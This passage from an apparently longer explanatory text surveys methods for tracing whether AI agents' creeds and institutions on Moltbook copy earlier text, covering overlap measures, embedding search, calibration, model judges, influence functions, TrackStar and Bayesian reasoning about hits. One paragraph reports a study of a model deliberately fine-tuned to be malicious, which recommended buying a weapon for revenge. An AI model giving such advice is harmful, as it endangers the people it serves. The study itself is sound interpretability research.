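Counting rewordings makes the models look much less original than human writers. Many of their long passages have no exact match on the web but are close to something already there. Exact search alone would therefore tend to make an agent's sermon seem newer than it was.

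The last row concerns post-training. When only exact matches count, training on human feedback seems to make a model's writing considerably more derivative, but most of that effect disappears when rewordings count too. Lu and colleagues suspect that this training pushes models towards a style that people prefer. The model would then use stock phrases more often, while its content stayed about as close to existing text as before. If that is right, a creed from a chat model should be easier to find by its wording than a creed from the same model before post-training.

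The matches in machine text also came from fewer documents. The researchers needed an average of 13.4 documents to match at least half the words in a model's text, and 41.2 for a human author's. It may therefore be worth reading the top dozen documents in full when searching for sources of an agent's sermon.

The Creativity Index measures overlap with older text, but readers' opinions of a text seem to depend on other things. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected ratings of 100 short stories written by people and 100 written by language models. The index had almost no correlation (0.07) with how creative readers found the stories.

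### Searching for a claim by its meaning

To find a claim that has been completely reworded, a search has to compare whole passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a single list of numbers. The model takes context into account, so "shell" contributes something different in a passage about crabs than in a software manual. The searcher embeds the claim with the same model and looks for the passages closest to it by cosine similarity.

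In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) did this for the full pretraining corpora of SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models. They cut the corpora into passages of 512 tokens, each repeating the last 50 tokens of the one before, so that any sentence of up to 50 tokens is whole in at least one passage. They have released the passages, embeddings and indexes, about 20 TB in total, so others can search the same corpora.

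Cutting up a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens in this way would produce about 3 billion passages. Comparing a query with every passage is possible but slow, so large searches usually use approximate nearest-neighbour search. One common index links each passage to a few dozen similar ones. A search starts at one passage and keeps moving to linked passages that are closer to the query until it finds none closer. It checks a tiny fraction of the passages and usually ends up near the best match, but it can miss it. *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026) uses such an index, with 32 links per passage, for collections of 100,000 passages or more. It describes the choice between exact and approximate search as negligible at the sizes it tested but critical for large collections. A searcher can estimate how many matches the search misses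 by using reworded versions of passages known to be in the corpus as queries and counting how many of the originals it returns.

Davydov and colleagues retrieved the 100 passages closest to each text, then reranked them with ColBERTv2, a slower method that keeps a separate list of numbers for every token and matches each token of the query with its closest partner in the passage. This resembles Word Mover's Distance, except that a token's numbers depend on its context. The reranking compared pieces of 50 to 500 tokens, so it could find a short match inside a long passage. But the first step used the whole text to choose the 100 candidates. For a creed, searching for each claim separately would be better, because the passages closest to a whole sermon may have nothing to do with one sentence in it.

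### Choosing a cut-off

A similarity of 0.75 means nothing by itself. Embedding searches tend to favour short documents and documents that have the relevant information near the beginning, and some subjects have far more text on the web than others. Davydov and colleagues therefore divided each score by the score that new human writing gets:

$$\text{calibrated score}=\frac{\text{similarity of the model's text to the corpus}}{\text{median similarity of new human text to the corpus}}$$

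The human text must be of the same length and kind and must not be in the corpus. A score of 1 means the model's text is as close to its training data as new human writing typically is, and a higher score means it is closer.

For a creed, the human text could be sermons and manifestos written after the newest page in the corpus. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that their median similarity is 0.60 and that the tenet "Memory is Sacred" with its gloss has 0.75. The tenet's calibrated score is then 0.75/0.60, or 1.25. This may not be high, because half of all human passages score above 1 by definition and the median doesn't show how widely they vary. If a quarter of the human passages also scored above 1.25, the tenet's score would be unremarkable. The method works well for comparing averages over many texts, which is what the researchers used it for. For a single tenet, a better cut-off is a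 score that only a few of the human passages reach, say one in twenty.

The main measurements come from 1,210 human documents, made up of Reddit posts and scientific papers. When the models continued a human text after reading its first 1,000 tokens, SmolLM scored about 1, and SmolLM2 came slightly closer to its training data. When they wrote without any text to continue, both scored higher, especially over short stretches. An agent on Moltbook is more like a model continuing a text, because it has plenty of text in its context. But the models in the study have at most 1.7 billion parameters, and it's unclear how far the results apply to the much larger models behind most agents.

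The study also found that instruction tuning, a form of post-training on examples of requests and answers, made the models' output considerably more novel. This seems to contradict Lu and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback made output less original. But the two studies used different models and kinds of post-training. Lu and colleagues also counted matching stretches of words, while Davydov and colleagues compared the meaning of longer pieces. A post-trained model could use more stock phrases and still combine them into passages that resemble no single document. Nobody appears to have tested both measures on the same models.

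Nonsense also scores as novel, because nothing in the corpus resembles it. In some tests, Davydov and colleagues dealt with this by keeping only correct answers to mathematics and logic questions. There is no such filter for religious doctrine. A low similarity score for "Context is Consciousness" could mean that the idea is new or that it is too muddled to resemble anything in the corpus.

### How similar topics hide the same claim

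Deguchi and colleagues describe embedding search as coarse because it often returns texts that share a topic with the query but differ in meaning. A single list of numbers represents a passage's subject, tone and genre as well as all its claims, so a claim that takes up one sentence out of thirty has little effect on the numbers.

Suppose someone searches for "keeping the record is a holy duty". The corpus may contain thousands of passages about parish registers, monastic scribes and church archives, most of which describe record-keeping without calling it a duty. It may also contain an essay about computer backups whose last line makes exactly this claim. The church passages will probably rank higher because they share the query's subject. If 5,000 of them do, a search that returns only the top 100 results will miss the essay.

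Shorter passages help, since a claim makes up more of a 50-token passage than of a 512-token one. However, passages a tenth as long make the index about ten times as large. Searching for the same claim in several vocabularies also helps. For example, the query "always save your logs, they are sacred" would be much closer to the essay on backups. The most thorough solution is to retrieve several thousand passages and have a language model check whether each one makes the claim.

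That check needs a fixed scale. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Scientific Novelty Detection* (2025) gives a model a new research idea and a list of existing ones, and asks it to score each pair. A score of 0 means that the new idea copies or rewords the old one, 0.3 that it is a subset of the old one, 0.5 that about half of the content overlaps, 0.7 that a little overlaps, and 1 that the ideas are distinct.

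A single score of this kind can hide which part of an idea matched. "Memory is Sacred" and its gloss contain three claims. An archivist's handbook might contain the first two and score 0.5, and a sermon might contain the last two and get the same score, although only the sermon describes looking after memory as a religious duty. It is better to ask the model a separate yes-or-no question about each claim.

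### Comparing institutions part by part

Separate questions are even more important when searching for institutions, because an institution's precedents may share none of its claims or vocabulary. The searcher starts from the neutral description of the institution's roles and parts and follows six steps.

1. List the parts of the institution and write the scoring rules before looking at any candidate.
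2. Retrieve candidates with BM25 and embedding search, using the neutral description as the query.
3. Add controls, which are institutions of the same general kind that have no suspected connection with the agents' one.
4. Rewrite every item in the same plain style, without names, dates or technical terms.
5. Shuffle the items and have at least two judges, people or models, score each part without knowing which items are controls.
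6. Compare the scores of the candidates with those of the controls.

One example is the legal system that an agent proposed on Moltbook on 7 February. The likely candidate for an earlier version is the online arbitration service Kleros. The controls are the escrow account in a house purchase, a small-claims court and a company payment card. In the table, 0 means the part is missing, 1 means something else serves the same purpose, and 2 means the same arrangement is present. The scores are only illustrative.

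| Part | Kleros | House-purchase escrow | Small-claims court | Company payment card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody neutral holds the buyer's payment | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A third party settles disputes | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| That party risks its own money | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A set limit on what a representative can spend | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Kleros has the highest total, but the third row matters most because none of the controls has the part listed there. The last row suggests that the agent's system may have more than one precedent, and that its spending limit may come from ordinary business practice.

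### How far to trust the judges

The closest large test of this kind of comparison comes from scientific research. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research documents written by language models. The experts scored the documents from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that the parts of the method matched those of one or two earlier papers one-to-one, 4 meant a mix of parts from two or three earlier works, and 1 meant a completely original proposal. On this scale, the Moltbook legal system might get a 4.

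The researchers then asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed. The authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Including cases where the authors could not be reached, the total was 18 (36%).

The published counts also give some idea of how reliable the experts were. The researchers contacted the supposed sources' authors only about documents that had first scored 4 or 5, and lowered the score when those authors disagreed. Of the 18 documents listed with a verified score, six ended up with a 2 or a 3, so the authors who replied rejected about a third of the claims. That is a high rate of disagreement for experts working in their own field, and clear answers are probably even rarer for creeds and courts.

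The 24% is hard to interpret for two reasons. The experts knew that a model had written the documents, and their instructions told them to presume plagiarism and search for it. The study also had no human-written proposals for comparison, so some human research might score just as badly. In an earlier study that Gupta and Pruthi cite, experts who read human and machine proposals in random order, without being told to look for copying, rated the machine ones as more novel. Judges who search hard find more sources, which is useful, but only controls can show how many sources they would find for any document.

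Automatic checks did worse. The system that generated most of the proposals already searched the scientific literature for similar papers, but it discarded only about 1% of its proposals. Every document the experts scored 5 had passed such checks.

*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) has a good method for testing a judge. It measures how often the judge rejects research proposals that are known ideas in disguise (the catch rate) and how often the judge rejects ideas that researchers later carried out successfully (the false-alarm rate). The paper then removes the source of each disguised idea from the collection and tests the judge again. With made-up numbers, a judge might reject 70% of the disguised ideas and 30% of the good new ones, a difference of 40 points. If it still rejected 55% of the disguised ideas without the sources, only 15 of the 70 points would depend on having the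 sources to compare.

The same test works for institutions. A searcher can run the comparison with and without Kleros among the candidates. If the judges report a close match nearly as often without Kleros, they are responding to something about the agent's proposal, perhaps its familiar tone, and the match with Kleros is weak evidence.

Model judges can score thousands of items, but they have biases that remain even when the writers' names are hidden. In the story experiment by Tutone and colleagues, neither the people nor the model judge knew who had written which story. People rated the human and machine stories as about equally creative, at 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The model gave every machine story a perfect 5 for creativity, and the human stories an average of 4.90. On the human stories, its ratings agreed only weakly with people's, with rank correlations of 0.23 for creativity and 0.01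 for surprise.

These were ratings of stories, and rating a story is more a matter of taste than judging whether an institution has a particular part. The highest agreement, 0.31, was for elaboration, which depends on concrete things like length and detail. This is some reason to expect better agreement on narrow questions such as "Does the arbitrator lose money after a bad ruling?" But the preference for machine text could still distort a comparison in which an agent wrote one description and people wrote the others, so the fourth step rewrites everything in the same style.

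Two judges can also appear to agree more than they really do. Most parts are missing from most candidates, so judges who answer "missing" nearly every time will usually give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two judges each answer "missing" 90% of the time and agree on 90% of all parts, they would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44. This is only moderate agreement, so the searcher should look at which parts the judges disagreed about. If one of those parts is the arbitrator's stake, the case for Kleros as a precedent is much weaker than its total suggests.

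## Training-data attribution: which documents influenced the output

If a search finds "Memory is Sacred" in an old blog post, the model may or may not have learned anything from that post. Training-data attribution uses the model itself to try to find out.

Training-data attribution estimates how much the probability of the output would change if the developer left one document out of training and changed nothing else. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent's model gives the tenet a probability of 1 in 1,000 at the point where the agent wrote it. If a model trained without the blog post gives it 1 in 1,100, the post hardly mattered. If that model gives it 1 in a million, the agent would almost certainly not have written the tenet without the post.

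Researchers usually express this as a change in loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability, so that a higher loss means a less probable output:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{LOO}}(z,z')=\mathcal{L}(\theta_{-z},z')-\mathcal{L}(\theta^*,z')$$

Here z is the document, z′ is the output (usually called the query), and θ* and θ₋z are the model's parameters after training with and without z. "LOO" means "leave one out". A positive value means the document supported the output. In the example, leaving out the post raises the loss by 0.1 in the first case and 6.9 in the second.

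Measuring exactly how much each document influenced an output would require fully retraining the model once per document. OLMo 2 32B Instruct has 3.2 billion training documents, so researchers can only estimate the influence.

### The influence function

The most common estimate is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and machine-learning researchers adapted to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive it from the leave-one-out definition:

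$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{LOO}}(z,z')\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^*,z')^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^*,z)$$

The derivation gives the document an adjustable weight in the training loss. Lowering that weight by 1/n, where n is the number of documents, removes the document. The formula is used to calculate how fast the parameters would start to change as the weight falls, on the assumption that this rate stays constant until the document is removed.

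- ∇L(θ*, z) is the gradient of the document's loss. It has one number for each parameter, which gives how fast the loss on the document would rise if that parameter increased. It shows how strongly the document pulled on each parameter during training.
- H is the Hessian, a table of numbers that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final parameters. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the pull into a movement. Where the loss curves sharply, the rest of the data hold the parameters in place, and removing one document moves them only a little.
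- ∇L(θ*, z′) is the gradient of the query's loss. Multiplying by it converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the loss on the output.

Most papers leave out 1/n, because it is the same for every document and doesn't affect the ranking. Some also put a minus sign in front, because they measure the effect of giving a document more weight.

The smallest possible example is a model with one parameter, θ, which is its guess at a typical number. The training data are the ten numbers 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². Training minimizes the average loss by setting θ to the mean, 3. The question is how much the loss on the query 2 would change if the 6 had not been in the data.

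1. The gradient of the loss on any number is θ − x. For the query it is 3 − 2 = 1.
2. For the 6, it is 3 − 6 = −3.
3. The loss on every number has the same curvature, 1, so H and its inverse are both 1.
4. The predicted change is 1/10 × 1 × 1 × (−3) = −0.30.

This model is easy to retrain without the 6. The other nine numbers add up to 24, so the new mean is 2.67. The loss on the query falls from 0.50 to 0.22, a change of −0.28, because the 6 was moving the mean away from 2. Removing one of the 1s instead raises the loss, with a predicted change of +0.20 and a true change of +0.25.

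The prediction for the 6 is slightly off for two reasons. The formula estimates that θ moves by 0.30, but it actually moves by 0.33, and the formula treats the loss as a straight line although it is a curve. The two errors partly cancel. Both become negligible when there are millions of numbers, since removing one number barely moves the mean.

### Why large networks break the assumptions

The formula can be inaccurate for language models, even though their enormous numbers of training documents should make it very accurate, because it also assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. In a large network the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions, and developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum. If the loss in the one-parameter example were flat, H would be 0 and the formula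 would divide by zero. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the curvature, but Bae and colleagues, whom Sindlinger and colleagues cite, found that such fixes shift the result away from the leave-one-out effect.

The Hessian is also far too big to calculate. It has one entry for each pair of parameters, so for a model with 8 billion parameters it has 64 billion billion entries. Every practical method replaces it with something simpler.

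Even the exact leave-one-out effect is a questionable target. Two training runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models because they start from different random numbers or read the documents in a different order, and the effect of one document may be smaller than that difference. Leaving out one document at a time also misses the combined effect of documents. If a corpus contains 1,000 copies of a sermon, removing any one copy changes almost nothing, even if removing all of them would have kept the model from learning the sermon's ideas. The King James verses behind the church's creation story are an extreme case.

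It is unclear how well influence scores predict the effects of real retraining. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which the scores corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing documents or changing their weight.

### TrackStar

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) used a five-step method called TrackStar to score every passage in the pretraining corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model. They trained the model on a version of C4 with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages.

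1. It calculates the gradient of the loss for each passage, counting all the tokens. For a query, it counts only the tokens that the model wrote, given the prompt that came before them.
2. It divides each number in the gradient by the typical size of that parameter's gradients, which the training software has already recorded. Otherwise a few parameters with huge gradients would dominate the result.
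3. It multiplies the gradient by a random matrix, which shrinks it from 8 billion numbers to 65,536. Gradients that were similar before this step stay approximately similar after it.
4. It reduces the weight of patterns that many gradients share, using a small table that stands in for the Hessian. The researchers build this table partly from the queries, so that it also tones down whatever the queries have in common. Every question built on one of their templates, for example, contains the words "is located in the following country", and without this correction passages that merely resemble the template rank too high.
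5. It scales every gradient to the same length and compares passages with the query by cosine similarity, as an embedding search does.

The passages go through these steps only once, and the stored gradients then work for any query. For C4, they take up 87 TB. Without the scaling in the last step, long, irrelevant passages fill the top of the ranking.

The researchers tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located. They used a separate model, which judges whether one text implies another, to check whether any of the ten highest-ranked passages stated the fact. To measure whether the passages affected the model's prediction, they gave the finished model one more training step on each of the ten passages separately, recorded the change in the probability of the right answer, and averaged the changes.

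| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko, an embedding model | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25, which never uses the model, was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but TrackStar was much better at finding passages that change the model's prediction. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, even sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose. The documents that most influence an output are therefore not always the ones that state the same thing.

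The test itself may produce part of the advantage in the last column. A training step moves the parameters roughly along the passage's gradient, so its effect on the answer depends on how well that gradient aligns with the query's, which is close to what TrackStar calculates. The test also adds a passage at the end of training, whereas influence is defined by the effect of leaving one out. Chang and colleagues say that leaving passages out is not practical at this scale.

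The retrieved passages show how a document can influence a statement without making the same claim. For the statement that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, TrackStar's top passage says that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw, which is the same kind of sentence but has nothing to do with Disneyland. For the statement that a poet's native language is Dutch, the top passage says that he was born in Amsterdam, from which one could guess the language. For Cadillac's founding in Detroit, the top passage is an advertisement for a comics podcast, which appears to be noise.

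For the tenet "Memory is Sacred", training-data attribution might rank pages that call a river or a Sunday sacred as the most influential documents. These pages would be useless to someone looking for an earlier version of the tenet, but they could still be the reason the model finished the sentence as it did.

BM25's success also depends on the type of question. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) found that BM25 beat attribution methods at locating the training examples behind real facts, but that attribution methods were much more competitive on invented facts whose wording varied between the examples and the questions. Precedents for a tenet usually share few words with it, so BM25's lead would probably shrink in a search for them.

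### A test with retrained models

An influence score is hard to check because nobody knows which documents a large model learned a given thing from. Sindlinger and colleagues avoided this problem by training small models on data they had filtered themselves.

1. Choose a property that the model could learn, such as a rule of grammar or a fact, and remove every sentence that has the property from the corpus.
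2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one.
3. Keep only the test questions that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong. The removed sentences must have taught the full model to answer these.
4. Rank the training sentences by their influence on the full model's answers, and count how many of the top ten are sentences that the filter had removed.

The researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the right answer minus their influence on a wrong one. "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" differ only in the pronoun, so most of a training sentence's influence on them cancels out, and what remains should concern the reflexive pronoun.

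The models used the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers compared TrackStar with two other influence methods. GradSim ignores the curvature of the loss, and K-FAC approximates it more closely than TrackStar does. These are the results from the largest models.

| What the removed sentences taught | Example | Share of the top ten, best influence method | BM25 |
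|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | up to 86% | lower |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | up to 51% | about the same |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | up to 51% | lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% | 100% |
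| Facts | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% (26% for the model trained on Wikipedia) | lower |

K-FAC was the best method for all four kinds of grammar, TrackStar was the best for facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest.

BM25 beat the other methods on reflexives, probably because the right and wrong sentences differ in a single word. Subtracting the wrong sentence's BM25 score from the right one's leaves only that word's contribution, so the top results are sentences containing "himself". The same subtraction hurts BM25 on facts. When the right answer is "France" and the wrong one is "Germany", any sentence that mentions France scores well, even if it doesn't mention Paris.

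Most of the other sentences in the top ten were related to the property in some way. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it links a boy with a masculine pronoun. For facts in the Wikipedia model, only 19% of the top ten sentences contained both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% contained just one. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", were also common. The researchers blame these on scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

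The results for facts come from a small part of the test. Removing the sentences that state a fact often didn't stop the model from learning it, so only 52 facts in the main corpus and 261 in Wikipedia met the third condition. The researchers also trained each model only once, and OLMo 2's training data is about 800 times larger than their largest corpus. The test is still the best available check of influence methods on pretraining data, because the retrained models show which sentences mattered.

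Its subtraction could be useful for tracing a creed. A searcher could take each document's influence on "Memory is Sacred" and subtract its influence on a control such as "Memory is seasonal". Documents that only help the model write short sentences about memory would then rank lower. A creed has no wrong answer to compare against, so averaging over several controls would be safer.

### What high scores pick out

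Some outputs depend less on particular documents than others do. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared there, even when it was elsewhere in the sample.

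The documents that influenced the mathematical answers often showed how to solve that type of problem, for instance with a formula or code. A document that influenced the answer to one question about the slope of a line also tended to influence answers to other slope questions, even when the numbers differed. This was not true of factual questions.

A model may write a creed by applying a general form learned from many documents, rather than by recalling a particular one. A model trained on the Ten Commandments, the Scout Law and many company mission statements can produce a short list of solemn principles on any subject. One could test this by ranking documents by their influence on each of the five tenets, and on control slogans about whales written by the same model. Documents that rank high on all the lists supply the general form. A document that ranks high only for "Memory is Sacred"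 is a much better candidate for the source of that tenet.

It is unclear whether larger models rely more on documents that state the same thing as their output. Chang and colleagues found that this reliance increased as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, but the figures of 55% and 30% from Ruis and colleagues suggest that it decreases with size. The two teams used different methods and questions, and most agents run on larger models than either team studied.

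Influence scores can also reflect incidental details of an output instead of the behavior being investigated. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, studied a model they had deliberately made malicious by further training. Asked about revenge, it recommended buying a weapon and mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws in passing. Standard influence functions traced this answer to training examples about topics like legal terms and tax relief, which fit those details but have nothing to do with the malice.

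Their alternative replaces the query's loss with a concept. The researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to malice, then looked for the training examples that strengthened it. They found examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining the model reduced malicious answers more when the concept method chose the examples than when standard influence functions did.

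The evidence comes from small fine-tuning datasets, and nobody has shown that it carries over to pretraining. But the problem would arise with a sermon by a Crustafarian agent, which might mention lobsters, files and timers repeatedly. A searcher interested in the idea that memory is sacred would have to collect passages that treat memory as sacred and passages that don't, find the direction that separates them, and trace that direction instead of the sermon.

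Influence methods do worse when more documents state the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model made-up facts and varied the number of differently worded documents that stated each one. With one document per fact, an influence method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50, it found less than 10%. A method close to K-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. BM25 did well at every level of repetition, helped by the unusual names in the made-up facts.

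Influence methods can miss an obvious source partly because a few words in a document usually contain all the relevant evidence, and averaging over the whole document dilutes it. They can also give too little credit to text the model already knows well. For a word to which the model gives probability p, the ordinary gradient has a factor of 1 − p. If the model is 99% sure of the next word, the gradient is a hundredth of what it would be without that factor. By the end of training, a model has probably seen "darkness was upon the face of the deep" so often that it predicts "deep" with near certainty. An influence method could therefore give almost no credit to Genesis, one of the most obvious sources of the church's creation story.

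Yu and colleagues remove the factor by using a different loss, then count only the highest-scoring words in each document. In their tests, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. Anyone tracing a creed whose phrasing has well-known precedents should use such a correction.

### What tracing a tenet requires

These methods all require the model's training documents and its parameters, which are needed to compute the gradients. Anthropic has released neither for Claude Opus 4.5, so outsiders can't trace a creed written by an agent that runs on it to particular training documents. They could do so for a creed written by an OLMo agent that they had asked to found a religion, as long as they saved everything the agent read.

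Calculating influence requires the saved context because influence depends on the probability of the tenet given everything that came before it. An OpenClaw agent reads in the default SOUL.md that its files are its memory, which already makes a solemn sentence about memory more likely. Calculating influence for "Memory is Sacred" without that file would explain why a model might produce the phrase unprompted, which isn't what happened.

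The context's influence is much easier to measure. A researcher with the model's parameters can delete one file from the context and recalculate the tenet's probability exactly, in seconds. If, for example, the tenet had a probability of 1 in 50 with the full context and 1 in 5,000 without SOUL.md, the file would lower the loss by 4.6. A score from the full influence formula, including the 1/n, is on the same scale, so a researcher can compare the file with any single training document. TrackStar's scores don't allow this comparison because scaling the gradients leaves only a ranking.

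Processing the training data takes a lot of storage or compute. OLMo 2's training data has about 29 times as many tokens as C4, so an index like TrackStar's would take up around 2,500 TB. Ruis and colleagues avoided storing an index, but ranking the whole pretraining corpus for a single query would have taken about as much compute as pretraining the model, so they ranked a sample of 2.5 billion tokens. A sample that size from a trillion-token corpus would have a 1 in 400 chance of including any particular blog post. Calculating influence only for documents that BM25 or an embedding search has already found takes less compute, but it can't find a document that both searches missed.

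Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, train the model briefly on the output, once to make it more probable and once to make it less probable, and look for the training texts whose loss changes most. They report that the method outperforms earlier ones and can trace style as well as facts. Tracing style would be useful for a creed, whose tone is harder to explain than its subject. But the method requires running the model over all the candidate texts again for each output traced.

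Post-training data is the most practical place to start. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct it comes to roughly 1.6 billion tokens, fewer than Ruis and colleagues ranked. A researcher could check the ranking, as Kowal and colleagues did, by removing the highest-ranked examples and repeating that stage of training, which takes far less compute than repeating pretraining.

Tracing the tenet back to pretraining data requires an extra assumption because agents run on models that post-training has since changed. Ruis and colleagues computed the documents' gradients on the model before post-training and the queries' gradients on the model after it, assuming that post-training had not changed the curvature in a way that mattered.

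### Reading a list of influential documents

A ranked list of influential training documents is most useful for checking a precedent that a search has already found. For example, a search for earlier versions of "Memory is Sacred", a tenet produced by an OLMo agent, might find an old essay on diaries that says memory is sacred. If attribution ranks that essay third among millions of documents and similar essays far lower, this is good evidence that the essay influenced the tenet. Retraining the model without the essay would give better evidence, but at OLMo's scale that would be too expensive to do for a single document.

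If the essay ranks in the middle, the case is less clear. The model may have learned little from it, or it may have learned the phrase from hundreds of similar pages, in which case each page gets a low score, as with copies of a sermon. A searcher can investigate by adding up the scores of all the pages that call memory sacred and comparing the total with that of an equally large group of control pages. The total is only approximate, since a group's influence is not always the sum of its members' influences.

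A flat list, in which no document scores much higher than the rest, is also hard to interpret. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) found that no small set of training examples was critical for learning a concept, so a flat list may mean that the model learned the idea from documents across the corpus. It may also mean that the method has failed. Running the same method on a phrase with a known source, preferably an obscure phrase that the model can still recite, helps distinguish the two. If the known source doesn't rank near the top, the flat list for the tenet is very weak evidence about where the tenet came from.

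A list of influential documents can't establish whether an agent's tenet is new, because those documents often make a different claim from the tenet. A person has to read them to see whether any is a precedent.

Documents influence an output by changing its probability, and software usually picks each word partly at random. If the tenet had a probability of 1 in 50, the list of influential documents helps explain why it wasn't 1 in 5,000, but not why the agent wrote this tenet instead of another that was about as likely. Asking the agent for a creed many times would show which tenets recur and are therefore worth tracing.

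Finally, different methods can produce different lists of influential documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim, even after others have failed to. An owner who wants to prove that an agent invented its religion could pick a method that spreads influence thinly over the whole corpus, and a critic could pick one that favours documents sharing words with the output. As with search queries, the researcher should choose the methods before seeing any results, use at least two that work differently, and publish all the lists.

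## What a found precedent shows

Most people who find an older copy of an agent's phrase cannot run training-data attribution on the agent's model, so they have to judge from the match itself how likely it is that the agent's phrase derives from the older one.

### How far a hit should move a belief

A hit is evidence of derivation only to the extent that it would be less likely without derivation. A ratio of two probabilities measures this:

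$$\text{ratio}=\frac{P(\text{hit}\mid\text{the agents' text derives from an earlier one})}{P(\text{hit}\mid\text{it does not})}$$

Multiplying the odds before the search by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose agents produce a three-word slogan. The numbers here are made up. If the agents took the slogan from an earlier text, the search finds a copy with probability 0.9 rather than 1, because the corpus may lack the source or the search may miss it. If they composed it themselves, the search might still find a copy with probability 0.6, because short slogans also turn up by chance in a corpus of trillions of tokens. Finding a copy therefore multiplies the odds of derivation by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. Someone who began at even odds should now put the probability of derivation at 60%.

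For a long phrase of rare words, the second probability might be 0.01. The ratio is then 90, which raises a probability of 50% to 98.9%.

| Belief in derivation before the search | After a hit on the slogan (ratio 1.5) | After a hit on the long phrase (ratio 90) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 14% | 91% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 48% |

The lower rows matter because "the agents took this from some older text" is much more likely to be true than "the agents took this from this blog post". The second claim should start with a low probability, and a search hit for a slogan will barely raise it.

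The second probability in the ratio does nearly all the work. If the search were perfect, the 0.9 would become 1 and the ratio of 90 would become 100, which changes little. Control phrases are the way to estimate the second probability: if 12 of 20 controls also have a hit, it is about 0.6. Showing that it is as low as 0.01 takes many more controls. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, calibrate a related test with this rule:

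$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of controls that do at least as well}}{\text{number of controls}+1}$$

With no hits among 20 controls, p is 1/21, or about 0.05, and the ratio for the long phrase is 19. The searcher needs 99 controls without a hit to claim a ratio of 90.

### Between a hit and copying

The older document may not have been in the model's training data. If a searcher finds a page in a 2025 web crawl and thinks there is a one in three chance that the developer trained on it, the starting probability that the phrase came from that page must be below one in three, unless the agent opened the page. Matching a slogan can't raise the probability above that limit, but matching a long, rare phrase can, because it also makes it more likely that the page, or a copy of it, was in the training data.

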